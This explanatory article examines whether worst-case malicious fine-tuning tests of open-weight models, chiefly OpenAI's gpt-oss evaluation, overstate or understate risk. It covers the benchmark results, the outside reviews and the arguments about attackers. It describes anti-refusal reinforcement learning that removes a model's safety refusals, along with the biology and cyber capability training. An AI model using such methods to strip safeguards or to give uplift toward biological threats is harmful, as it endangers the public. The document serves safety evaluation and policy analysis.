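# Do worst-case fine-tuning tests overstate the risk of open-weight AI models?

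## What malicious fine-tuning tests do, and what the gpt-oss test found

Malicious fine-tuning (MFT) is a method for testing an AI model before its release. The developer takes a copy, trains it further to be as dangerous as possible in a field such as biology or hacking, and then measures what it can do. The method is meant for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and which nobody can recall once released. OpenAI introduced the term in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and published the results of an MFT test on the larger one.

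The test gives the highest performance the evaluators could reach, called a capability ceiling. They use it to estimate the most that a specified kind of attacker could achieve. People disagree about whether this ceiling is well above what a real attacker would achieve, and much of the disagreement is about what the evaluators trained the model on, what they measured and which other models they compared it with.

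### Why testing the released model is not enough

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what text it produces for a given input. gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion of them. Developers set these numbers in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a huge number of documents. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, reasons through problems and uses tools. This process is expensive. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of computing time on Nvidia H100 chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Fine-tuning is further training that starts from finished weights. It usually costs far less, because the model already has most of the knowledge and the new training only has to redirect or extend it.

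Reinforcement learning (RL) is one way to fine-tune a model. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (a program or another model) scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out the right answer in advance, so RL suits tasks where success is easier to recognise than to produce, such as breaking into a test server. The model learns whatever behaviour is rewarded, so if a developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests by rewarding refusals, someone else can later train it to comply by rewarding compliance.

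OpenAI filtered the pre-training data for gpt-oss to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. In post-training, it taught the model to refuse unsafe requests. When a company keeps a closed model on its own servers, it can also watch for misuse, block accounts and patch weaknesses when someone finds them. It can do none of this once the weights are public. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory and the larger one fits on a single data-centre chip, so an attacker can work with either in private.

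Developers took little account of this in their usual safety tests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), in which OpenAI researchers describe the gpt-oss test, points out that recent open-weight releases, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had come with figures on how often the model refuses unsafe prompts. Those figures cover only the model as released, not what a determined person can turn it into. People had already posted "uncensored" versions of several open models, including R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

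In the gpt-oss test, the released model scored zero on a set of questions about how to create a biological threat, because it refused to answer. After training that removed the refusals, and before the evaluators had added any biology data, it scored about 62%. A developer who tested only the released version would have missed this knowledge. The 62% figure comes from Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an unofficial and apparently machine-generated summary of the paper that gives values for the bars in its charts. The figure is therefore approximate, but the increase is clearly large.

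### Uplift, marginal risk and absolute risk

How dangerous a model is depends on its uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the best alternative, such as the internet alone. A model can score high on dangerous questions and still give no uplift, for example if it only recites facts from a textbook the person already owns.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a model reaches the High threshold when it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. In biology, the model must give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating known biological threats. Nobody can test that directly without helping a novice build a weapon, so evaluators use proxy benchmarks, which are sets of mostly harmless questions or tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity. A typical task is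 finding the mistake in an ordinary laboratory procedure.

Absolute risk is the total risk at a given level of capability, whatever else is already available. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. If several equally capable models are already free to download, another one adds little marginal risk, even if the absolute risk is high. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had given it for earlier releases, reasoning that little can be done about an open model after its release.

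### The assumed attacker

An MFT test needs a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what resources they have and how they would cause harm. Without one, "worst case" has no limit, since a rich enough state could train its own model. In the gpt-oss test, the attacker has technical expertise, knowledge of machine learning, strong infrastructure for RL and the ability to collect specialised data on harmful subjects. They also have a large computing budget, for which Wallace and colleagues give seven figures in US dollars as an example. The attacker can do substantial further training on an existing model, but lacks the expertise and computing power to build one as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

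OpenAI's researchers played this attacker using the internal RL system that the company uses to train its own reasoning models. One of the main disputes is how many real attackers could do anything similar.

The Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability, and the test covered two of them, biology and cybersecurity. The researchers left out the third, a model's ability to speed up AI research, because gpt-oss was not close to the High threshold and they thought a modest amount of further training was unlikely to change that. In biology and cybersecurity, they looked for improvement in particular high-risk skills. They did not expect dramatic changes in general ability, because OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive RL.

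### The training, step by step

The first step was anti-refusal training, which makes a model comply with requests it was taught to refuse and need not add knowledge or skill. Wallace and colleagues ran an extra stage of RL that rewarded answers complying with unsafe prompts. Refusal rates fell to nearly zero, and with light adjustment of the training settings the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This was unsurprising, because earlier researchers had removed the safeguards from open-weight models with simpler methods.

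In biology the researchers then tried to raise the model's ability as well. They started from a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b and ran RL in which the model could search the web and read pages while it reasoned. They chose web browsing because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that it raises scores on biological risk tests substantially. The training data were of five kinds:

- public question sets in biology and chemistry, some of them about laboratory procedures;
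- OpenAI's own biology and chemistry sets, including one on tacit knowledge (practical skill that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by doing or by watching others), which it made with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific;
- a synthetic set of laboratory procedures into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find;
- the browsing tasks that OpenAI had used to train Deep Research, its web research agent;
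- the data from the anti-refusal step.

The researchers used the synthetic set to train the model to find errors in procedures, the skill on which it lagged furthest behind human experts in early experiments. In a footnote, they add that assembling some of these datasets probably takes more expertise than a novice has, which is part of why they regard the result as an upper bound on what a novice could gain.

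The cyber run used capture-the-flag challenges, hacking-competition puzzles in which players exploit a deliberately flawed program or break a cipher to recover a hidden string, the "flag". The researchers trained the model on 264 of them, at high-school, college and unclassified levels. It worked in an isolated computing environment with common security tools and could browse the web. Many solutions are online, so the researchers had o3 list sites that carried them, then blocked those sites and any page containing the flag. They kept the professional-level challenges out of training and used them for the final evaluation.

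Training is only one form of elicitation, which means any method of drawing out the most a model can do. Others include tools, prompting and repeated sampling, and the researchers tried some of these too. In biology, they had many copies of the model answer the same question and took the most common answer, but this brought no improvement. They also checked whether an attacker could easily gain by restoring the biology data that had been filtered out of gpt-oss's training. They gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. The two models performed about equally on biology, so the filtering seems to have reduced gpt-oss's ability only a little, and an attacker who reversed it might gain little. This evidence is indirect, and the researchers list additional pre-training on the filtered documents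 among the things that could have raised the scores.

### The biology benchmarks and their expert baselines

Most of the biology result comes from four internal benchmarks. Each has a baseline score from people with relevant doctorates, but the baselines are not all of the same type.

ProtocolQA consists of 108 questions about published laboratory procedures that have been altered to include a serious error. Given the procedure and the failed outcome, the model must explain in a short answer how to fix the procedure. OpenAI gave the same questions to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience, and reports a baseline of 54%. In OpenAI's paper, Wallace and colleagues describe that figure as the 80th-percentile score, but OpenAI's model card calls it the consensus score and adds a median of 42%.

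Gryphon Free Response is the set where the released model scored zero. Its questions ask for long answers about five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release, and another AI model grades the answers against a detailed marking scheme. The expert baseline is about 20%. Unlike the other three sets, this one is not a harmless proxy, and it was the only one where refusals substantially lowered the score.

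Tacit Knowledge is a multiple-choice test on the same five stages, written so that the answers are obscure to anyone who has not worked in the field or tried the procedure. The baseline is 80%, the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. A group's most common answers usually score higher than most of its members do, and OpenAI reports a score of 63% for the 80th-percentile expert.

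Scientists built TroubleshootingBench, a new benchmark, by writing out procedures they had used in the laboratory that are not available online, then introducing realistic mistakes in carrying them out and describing what went wrong. It has three questions on each of 52 procedures. Twelve experts answered one question per procedure, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. Of the four, this is the hardest for a model to pass by having seen the answers before.

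SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, supplied four more tests. They covered handling particular pathogens, basic molecular biology methods, troubleshooting virology experiments, and expertise that only a few specialists have. gpt-oss cannot process images, so on the virology test all the models answered only the 101 questions that do not need images.

### The biology results

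The main comparison was with a version of o3 without refusals. o3 was one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time, and OpenAI had already judged it to be below the High threshold. The researchers also tested three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), but did not give them comparable fine-tuning or tools. The table shows percentages from the charts as Papernotes gives them, next to OpenAI's expert baselines.

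| Benchmark | Expert baseline | gpt-oss-120b as released | gpt-oss-120b after MFT | Best of the three other open models | o3 without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | 80 | 68.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 |
| Gryphon Free Response | about 20 | 0.0 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) | 72.0 |
| ProtocolQA | 54 | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 39.2 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 32.2 |

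Wallace and colleagues write that the tuned model scored one point above o3 on Tacit Knowledge and below it on the other three tests, but o3 scores highest on Tacit Knowledge in both the model card and the table above. The difference may be partly because the paper reports on a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card on the release version, so their numbers are not exactly comparable. A one-point gap in either direction means little on tests where some margins of error span several points.

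The comparison with experts matters more, and it varies widely between benchmarks. On Gryphon Free Response, the tuned model scored more than three times the approximate expert baseline. On ProtocolQA, it reached about half of the expert score, even after training aimed at that skill. The model was good at answering written questions about biology but weak at working out why a procedure had failed, and troubleshooting is arguably closer to what a novice in a laboratory would need.

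Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to anti-refusal training and browsing. On Gryphon Free Response, nearly all of the gain came from removing refusals. On Tacit Knowledge, removing refusals made no real difference, and web access added about eight points. The specialised biology data, which would be the hardest part for an outsider to reproduce, added 0.3 to 4.6 points depending on the benchmark, if the Papernotes values are right.

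The tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average across SecureBio's tests. Papernotes has figures for both models on three of those tests, with means of 50.1% and 50.4%. Wallace and colleagues also report that the tuned model led DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing by roughly 3 to 5 points. They had not built a browsing version of R1 themselves, so they used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that appears to be R1 with web access added. In the Papernotes figures, this lead holds on three of the four tests. The tuned model was about eight points behind on virology troubleshooting, which would reduce its average lead across all four to about one point. That test has only 101 questions, so the eight-point gap could well be chance.

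SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned model by hand and gave it longer design tasks. According to OpenAI's summary, the model generally did better than an untuned DeepSeek R1-0528 but fell short of o3 in reliability and depth.

### The cyber results

Malicious fine-tuning did little to improve the model's cybersecurity performance. The tuned model's score on the professional challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and was 3 percentage points below o3's, according to OpenAI. The evaluators also tested the models in five simulated networks where an attack takes a chain of steps, and no model completed an attack unaided.

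Wallace and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the contrast with biology. The two changes that had helped most there could do little for the cyber tasks, because gpt-oss never refused them and web pages rarely helped it solve one. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too early, and training on a few hundred more puzzles did not fix them.

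### The outside review of the method

Before publication, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to comment on the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as highly urgent.

METR's own published account shows how narrow the exercise was. A recommendation was in scope only if it concerned catastrophic risk, dealt with better elicitation or additional evaluations, and was feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's capabilities as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. The early results it received came from a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini because the runs on gpt-oss-120b came later. METR worked under a nondisclosure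 agreement that let OpenAI review and approve the published account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, although at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper.

METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI counted 9 as adopted. (METR's own table adds up to 8, and the difference is probably one further item that METR calls partially addressed.) Six of the 17 were urgent, and several of these changed the test. METR asked for robustness checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version of the benchmark turned out to have overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed the problem and reran every model. METR also asked for training data closer to ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added the procedures with inserted errors. Three more requests concerned how scores grow with extra computing power when the model is used, what OpenAI assumed about attackers with few resources, and how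 much of a low score was due to refusals. METR considers all five requests implemented.

The sixth was a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and METR was not satisfied with OpenAI's answer. OpenAI first said that it decides by a holistic process, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

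The missing criteria matter because the main result depends on them. OpenAI argues from the scores that fine-tuned gpt-oss is no better than o3, that o3 is below High, and that gpt-oss is therefore below High too. Outsiders can check the first step against published numbers, but they have to take the second on trust. METR noted that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations and fallen short only on ProtocolQA, which suggested that this one benchmark could decide the classification. The choice of baseline also matters. On Tacit Knowledge, o3 scored about 77%, well above the 80th-percentile expert but just below the experts' majority answer. One reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap.

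METR also identifies a case that the threat model excludes. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate purposes and publish the new weights, which a malicious user could then use as a starting point. The start-up would have supplied the budget and expertise. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider this case.

### What OpenAI concluded

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such evidence internally, concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity even after malicious fine-tuning. To assess marginal risk, OpenAI compared the tuned model with existing open models and found that at least one came close to its score on most of the biology evaluations. Wallace and colleagues judge that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, but they caution that the results are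 noisy. They also acknowledge that they probably underestimate the worst case for the other open models because they did not fine-tune any of them.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* states that it makes no final determination of risk, which would also depend on threat models, available safeguards and other evidence. It addresses two narrower questions: how capable gpt-oss is compared with existing models, and how much more capable stronger elicitation could make it. The first version of the abstract says that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. The abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, instead ends with the belief that the "net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited".

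Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying on marginal risk alone. A series of open releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring the frontier to the High threshold or past it. They think even small open models could reach it if progress continues at a similar pace. The threshold was already close in August 2025, since OpenAI had begun treating one of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology a month earlier.

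### Whether later releases have had comparable tests

Published evaluations suggest that few developers have tested their open-weight models as thoroughly as OpenAI tested gpt-oss. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND study by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, a period that includes the gpt-oss release. The study argues that existing evaluation practice was developed around closed models and does not account for the particular risks of open ones, and it proposes four approaches better suited to open weights. One of the 37 families met all four, and most met none. The study did not count malicious fine-tuning tests, so it does not show how many developers ran one.

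Developers generally have not made open-weight models so hard to modify that malicious fine-tuning is no longer a concern. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), a comparison of AI companies' practices, lists GLM-4.6 and the Qwen3 family as released with full weights and no safeguards designed to withstand tampering. Anyone who wants to remove the refusals from those models can try the methods that have worked on others.

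One likely reason such tests are rare is that fine-tuning takes so much computing power. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that this makes evaluations involving tampering particularly hard to run across large numbers of models. OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model and said it lacked the capacity to do the same for every model it used as a comparison.

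## The case that these tests overstate risk, and the case that they understate it

OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss relied partly on an estimate of how dangerous an attacker could make it. If that estimate was too high, the release was safer than the scores implied, but if it was too low, an attacker might be able to push the model past the High threshold. People who think such estimates are too high can mean several different things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

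### Three meanings of "overstates"

Worst-case fine-tuning tests could overstate risk in three ways. First, evaluators could reach a higher capability ceiling than a typical attacker would, because they had better data, more skill or more computing power. Second, the scores could exaggerate the capability they are meant to measure. After training, a model might answer many more questions about laboratory procedures but be hardly any better at helping someone in a laboratory. Third, the capability could be real but lead to less damage than the scores suggest, because something else stops the attacker or because the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

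Each of these three claims can be true while the other two are false. Suppose only a handful of companies could do the training, but the tuned model really could talk a beginner through a failed experiment, and most would-be attackers lacked nothing else. The claim about attackers would be true, but the scores would be accurate and the capability would be as harmful as it looked. Now suppose anyone could copy the training cheaply, but it only taught the model to handle the style of the test questions. Ordinary attackers could then match the tested model, and a real gain in ability would still be dangerous, but only the claim about scores would be true because no such gain would have happened. If the training were cheap and the gain were real, but nobody could get hold of the pathogen, only the claim about harm would be true.

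A developer would respond differently to each claim that these tests overstate risk. If evaluators have more money and better data than attackers would, the developer could rerun the test with a smaller budget and public data. If the scores are misleading, it would need better benchmarks. If the capability is real but does little harm, it can keep the test but should draw a weaker conclusion from the results. The claims also need different evidence. For example, if novices with a chatbot fail in a laboratory, that does not help settle whether an outsider could have matched OpenAI's training.

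### The argument that the tests overstate risk

The fullest version of the argument combines points from several writers:

1. In a malicious fine-tuning test, evaluators report the best performance they can get with expert data, a professional training system and a large budget.
2. Most people who might misuse an open-weight model have none of these, so their version of it would be less capable.
3. The tests mainly measure explicit knowledge, which people can put into words. Making a biological weapon also takes tacit knowledge, which written questions capture poorly, so a rise in scores exaggerates the rise in practical help.
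4. Advice is only one of the things an attacker needs. They must also want to attack, obtain materials, produce the agent and release it effectively.
5. Much of the help is already available from the internet or from other models, and a release is responsible only for what it adds.
6. A release therefore adds less risk than the test scores suggest.

Premises 2 to 5 are independent of one another, so someone who rejects one can still reach the conclusion through the rest. However, the conclusion also needs an unlisted assumption that the test leaves out nothing that would make the risk larger. It also depends on how readers interpret the scores. OpenAI's researchers did not present theirs as a final measure of risk, so part of the argument is against a careless reading of such tests.

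Evaluators intend the ceiling to be above what a typical attacker would reach, because they want to know what the most capable attacker of a given kind could do. They should measure that attacker if a single successful attack could kill a very large number of people. In such cases, the ceiling is too high only if none of the most capable attackers could get near it.

How much an overestimate matters also depends on the result. The tuned gpt-oss stayed below High, so if the test exaggerated its abilities, the case for releasing it is stronger. An overestimate would do harm if a developer withheld a useful model because its evaluators reached a score that no real attacker could.

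### Who holds which premise

Wallace and colleagues give some support to the premise about attackers' resources, noting in a footnote that a novice probably could not have assembled some of the biology datasets. They did not conclude that the test exaggerates risk, and the footnote does not apply to the expert attacker they assumed for the training. It is an open question whether data would hold that expert back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* calls it unclear how much of a bottleneck the need for training data really is.

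Biosecurity scholars who stress tacit knowledge support the premise about measurement. One of them, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that threat assessments give too much weight to explicit information such as published procedures and AI-generated instructions. In her view, a model's troubleshooting advice is also explicit information. She argues that it does not give users the manual skill to follow it, and that users without training in the field cannot tell when it is wrong.

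She also objects to analysts who treat tacit knowledge as laboratory tips that someone could write down. Some of it is personal skill that people may not know they have, some belongs to a team and disappears when the team splits up, and some lies in how an organisation works. If she is right, OpenAI's multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge covers only the part that experts have put into words, and a model could do well on it without supplying the rest.

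Ouagrham-Gormley criticizes the habit of starting with worst-case scenarios, though she does not discuss fine-tuning tests. She thinks this habit can hide the trouble real users would have applying AI-generated instructions. She would rather have researchers observe what scientists can and cannot do with AI tools in their own experiments.

Olvera makes a similar complaint about evaluations in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI. Most evaluations test textbook knowledge, and few measure whether a model changes what people achieve in real laboratory work. She counts SecureBio's virology test, which OpenAI also used on gpt-oss, among the few attempts to go further, but leaves open whether it goes far enough. She concludes only that forecasts based on textbook knowledge mismeasure the threat, not that they overstate it. She adds that such forecasts would give no warning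 if AI tools began to acquire tacit knowledge, and she does not think tacit knowledge will always be a barrier.

Several sources support the premise that advice is only part of what an attacker needs. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that assessments concentrate on designing the agent, the first stage of a weapons programme, and neglect producing it, turning it into a weapon and fitting the stages together. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) likewise describes access to information as one part of a longer chain, and finds no detailed models or studies of how better information changes the risk across the whole chain. It also concludes that the AI models then available to the public did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with internet access alone. Those models were much weaker than today's, and the paper recommends further research as models improve.

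Motive is part of the same premise. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a magazine article, notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 new PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the magazine that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use them. The article also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who worries that malicious people of average ability could gain the skills from an AI. The rarity of past attacks fits both views. Better models would change little if attacks are rare because few people want to carry them out, but could change a lot if attacks are rare because the people who want to carry them out seldom have the skills.

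The last premise, that a release is responsible only for the risk it adds, comes from work on marginal risk. In the policy brief *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call the critical question about open models their marginal risk compared with closed models or older technology. They describe the evidence of this risk as "quite limited", and add that some interventions work better at downstream choke points than at the model itself. *AI safety is not a model property* goes further, arguing that a model lacks the context in which people use its answers, so the main defences have to be elsewhere, and open and closed releases may therefore differ little in safety.

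Evidence of marginal risk can be limited because there is little risk to find or because nobody has looked for it properly, so none of this amounts to a claim that the risk is small. In *Position: On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that the marginal risk is low in some cases, but they also find too little research to characterise it for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. Both works came out before the gpt-oss test, which was partly an attempt to supply such evidence.

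Some of these writers support worst-case testing. Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre, who helped write the 2023 brief, also helped write *Open Technical Problems*, which argues that evaluators must test open models under tampering to assess their practical risks.

The claim that the information is already out there is more contested. A September 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists said that language models may make dangerous knowledge easier for non-experts to reach, but that much of it, if not all, was already available to people who are good at searching. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that there is a stark difference between typing a question and getting all the information put together, and searching for the pieces yourself and probably failing. On his view, a model can add risk even if all the information it provides is already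 public.

### The argument that the tests understate risk

The case for understatement begins with the evaluators' own account. Wallace and colleagues list three reasons why they may have fallen short of the most that gpt-oss could do:

- Their training data were small in scale and covered the relevant skills incompletely. The cyber set had many cryptography puzzles, for example, but no real "zero-days", which are software flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about.
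- They gave the model only basic tools, such as a web browser or a command line. Other researchers had got better results from systems that help a model keep track of its progress and hand parts of a task to other AI agents. Specialist software, or a second model that picks the best of many attempts, might also have helped.
- Many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. Further pre-training, perhaps on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, might add more than reinforcement learning did.

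The researchers' other results make some of these reasons less worrying. Their comparison with o4-mini suggests that an attacker would gain little by restoring the filtered biology data. They also tried several extra methods on the cyber tasks, and none added more than four percentage points. The limits of the training data are harder to dismiss, because nobody can tell from a small dataset what effect a larger one would have had.

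More generally, a ceiling may be too low because evaluators can use only the methods that exist when they run the test. The weights stay available for good, so attackers can apply any better method that someone finds later. They also have no deadline like the 14 business days that limited what OpenAI's outside reviewers could propose.

According to *Open Technical Problems*, small amounts of fine-tuning and longer reasoning have raised models well above their advertised performance, and researchers do not understand these "capability overhangs" well in open-weight models. Studies of tampering have also concentrated on fine-tuning, although people can alter a model in other ways, such as merging it with another one. And a model does not always need to have learned dangerous facts to answer questions about them. In one experiment the paper describes, a model trained without knowledge of biological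 threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a document containing the answer.

The premise that most attackers could not match the evaluators may be true on the day of release and false two years later, because fine-tuning may become easier for more people to do. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) raised this concern long before gpt-oss.

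The threat model leaves out some people who could make the model more dangerous, such as the biology start-up in METR's account. METR noted that someone with more resources than OpenAI assumed could raise the model's dangerous capabilities by accident or on purpose. Wallace and colleagues also recognise that training a model for ordinary science could produce such capabilities as a by-product. An attacker would then only have to download the resulting model.

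Probably the best reply to the premise about attackers' resources is that one capable person or company can tune a model and make it available to everyone. People already share altered models widely. *Open Technical Problems* counts thousands of open text models tuned to disable their safeguards, and reports that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The text models are only a partial precedent, though, because removing a model's refusals is much easier than teaching it expert skills in biology, and fewer people could do the second.

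A test can also understate risk by leaving out parts of an attack. According to Transformer, most evaluations of AI and biology concern designing and producing a pathogen in a laboratory. Götting told the magazine that the operational side of an attack is less well understood. When the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995, it had not worked out where and how to release it, according to David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. Transformer suggests that today's models, which are already good at some kinds of logistics, might have helped. If so, a capable model could lower some of the obstacles that seem to limit the harm it can do. OpenAI's Gryphon questions do cover the release of an agent, but only as a written exercise.

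The most direct challenge to the scholars of tacit knowledge comes from the research organisation RAND. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. Their examples include a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and past efforts to write down the steps for producing contagious viruses. From these cases they identify the elements that make such projects succeed, and they argue that language models can describe them in words.

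The chemistry example may not apply to biology. Olvera points out that a trace of contamination usually doesn't matter in chemistry, whereas in biology a single stray bacterium can multiply and overrun a culture. Still, Brent and McKelvey dispute the point on which the measurement premise depends. If most of what a beginner needs can be put into words, written tests are a better guide to practical help than Ouagrham-Gormley allows.

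Together, these reasons make it likely that the true ceiling for gpt-oss was somewhat higher than OpenAI measured, though none shows by how much. Not all of them apply to marginal risk. OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, so the test may have overstated how much risk the release added even while understating what an attacker could do with gpt-oss.

### The view that it depends on the attacker

On another view, the dispute can't be settled until someone specifies the attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that evaluation results cannot be reliably interpreted unless they state which actor the evaluators had in mind. Zhang calls realism "an actor-relative property", meaning that a test can only be realistic for a particular kind of person or group. On this view, the same ceiling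 can be far too high for a lone beginner and too low for a well-funded team with years to spend.

Developers often don't specify which attackers they have in mind. Zhang reviewed the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that many describe attackers with labels such as "well-resourced" or "low-skilled" without defining them, while some describe no attacker at all. Two companies can therefore appear to be measuring the same risk while assuming different attackers. Zhang adds that this leaves comparisons of marginal risk without a stable reference point. He proposes that developers define an attacker profile, with six attributes such as time and money, before they run an evaluation.

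Two years earlier, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had similarly argued that much of the disagreement about the misuse of open models arose because past studies examined different parts of the problem and made different assumptions.

OpenAI did better than most because it stated a threat model for gpt-oss. But the test involved two different people. A well-funded expert does the training, while the High threshold for biology concerns a novice, whom OpenAI's policy defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The capability ceiling found by the test is a reasonable estimate of what the expert could build. It applies to the novice only if the expert helps or someone publishes the tuned model. Much of the argument about whether the test overstates risk is about how likely that is.

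Specifying the attacker makes a result easier to interpret, but it isn't enough to decide whether to release the model. Once the weights are public, every kind of attacker can use them. Even with a separate ceiling for each kind, a developer still has to judge how many such people exist and how much damage each could do. It also has to trust that its evaluators reached the ceiling. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This limitation is especially relevant to gpt-oss, because OpenAI used a low result as a reason for release.

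### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to a few questions:

- Could an attacker outside a leading AI company get the data, computing power and skill to match the evaluators? And if most could not, how likely is it that someone who can will publish the result?
- When a model's scores rise after fine-tuning, has it become better at solving practical problems it has not seen before, or has it mainly stopped refusing and learned what the test rewards?
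- How much more can a novice do in a laboratory with a model than with the internet alone? Ouagrham-Gormley's account implies a small difference, and Brent and McKelvey's a larger one.
- If a model's advice is good, which obstacles would still stop an attack, and could the same model help to overcome them?
- Do the arguments about tacit knowledge and materials have any force for cyberattacks, where the attacker works entirely on computers?
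- Should a developer judge a release by what it adds to the models people can already download, or by how dangerous the model is in itself?

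## Whether real attackers could match the evaluators' data, compute and skill

OpenAI's evaluators had an internal training system, specialist question sets, browsing data from a commercial product and a great deal of computing power. Most outsiders lack all of these. These advantages may have put the capability ceiling above what a real attacker could reach, depending on who the attacker is and how much each advantage added to the scores.

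### Evaluators and attackers compared

Zhang's taxonomy describes an attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. Technical sophistication is what the attacker can do with an AI model, from typing prompts to changing its weights. Prior domain knowledge is their expertise in biology, hacking or another dangerous field without help from AI. Organisational capacity is the size and structure of their group. Operational infrastructure is the equipment and facilities they can already use, and financial capacity is what else they could buy. Time horizon is how long they pursue the goal, including preparation.

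Zhang puts large-scale malicious fine-tuning in the $1 million to $10 million financial tier and cites the gpt-oss test as his example. He does not apply the other attributes to OpenAI. The rest of the table is therefore an estimate, made by applying his definitions to the published facts about the test and to three imagined attackers.

| Attribute | OpenAI's evaluators | Lone novice | Small skilled group | State programme |
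|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Expert or above | Basic: uses prompts in existing products | Expert: can change a model's weights | Expert or above |
| Prior domain knowledge (biology) | Skilled, through outside specialists | Aware: knows the concepts, can follow a procedure | Educated or Skilled | Skilled or Authoritative |
| Organisational capacity | Institutional: 100 people or more | Siloed: works alone | Group: about 4 to 12 people | Institutional |
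| Operational infrastructure | Extensive, for computing | General: only what the public can get | General or Privileged: perhaps a university laboratory | Extensive |
| Financial capacity | High: $1 million to $10 million | Minimal: under $1,000 | Low or Moderate: $1,000 to $1 million | Substantial: over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Not published | Days to months | Months or longer | Years |

The evaluators' financial tier comes from the budget that OpenAI assumed for its attacker. OpenAI has not said what the training cost.

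A state programme could match the evaluators in every respect, while a lone novice could match them in none except perhaps time. A small group is harder to judge because it may have people who can train a model but probably lacks the money and the supporting organisation.

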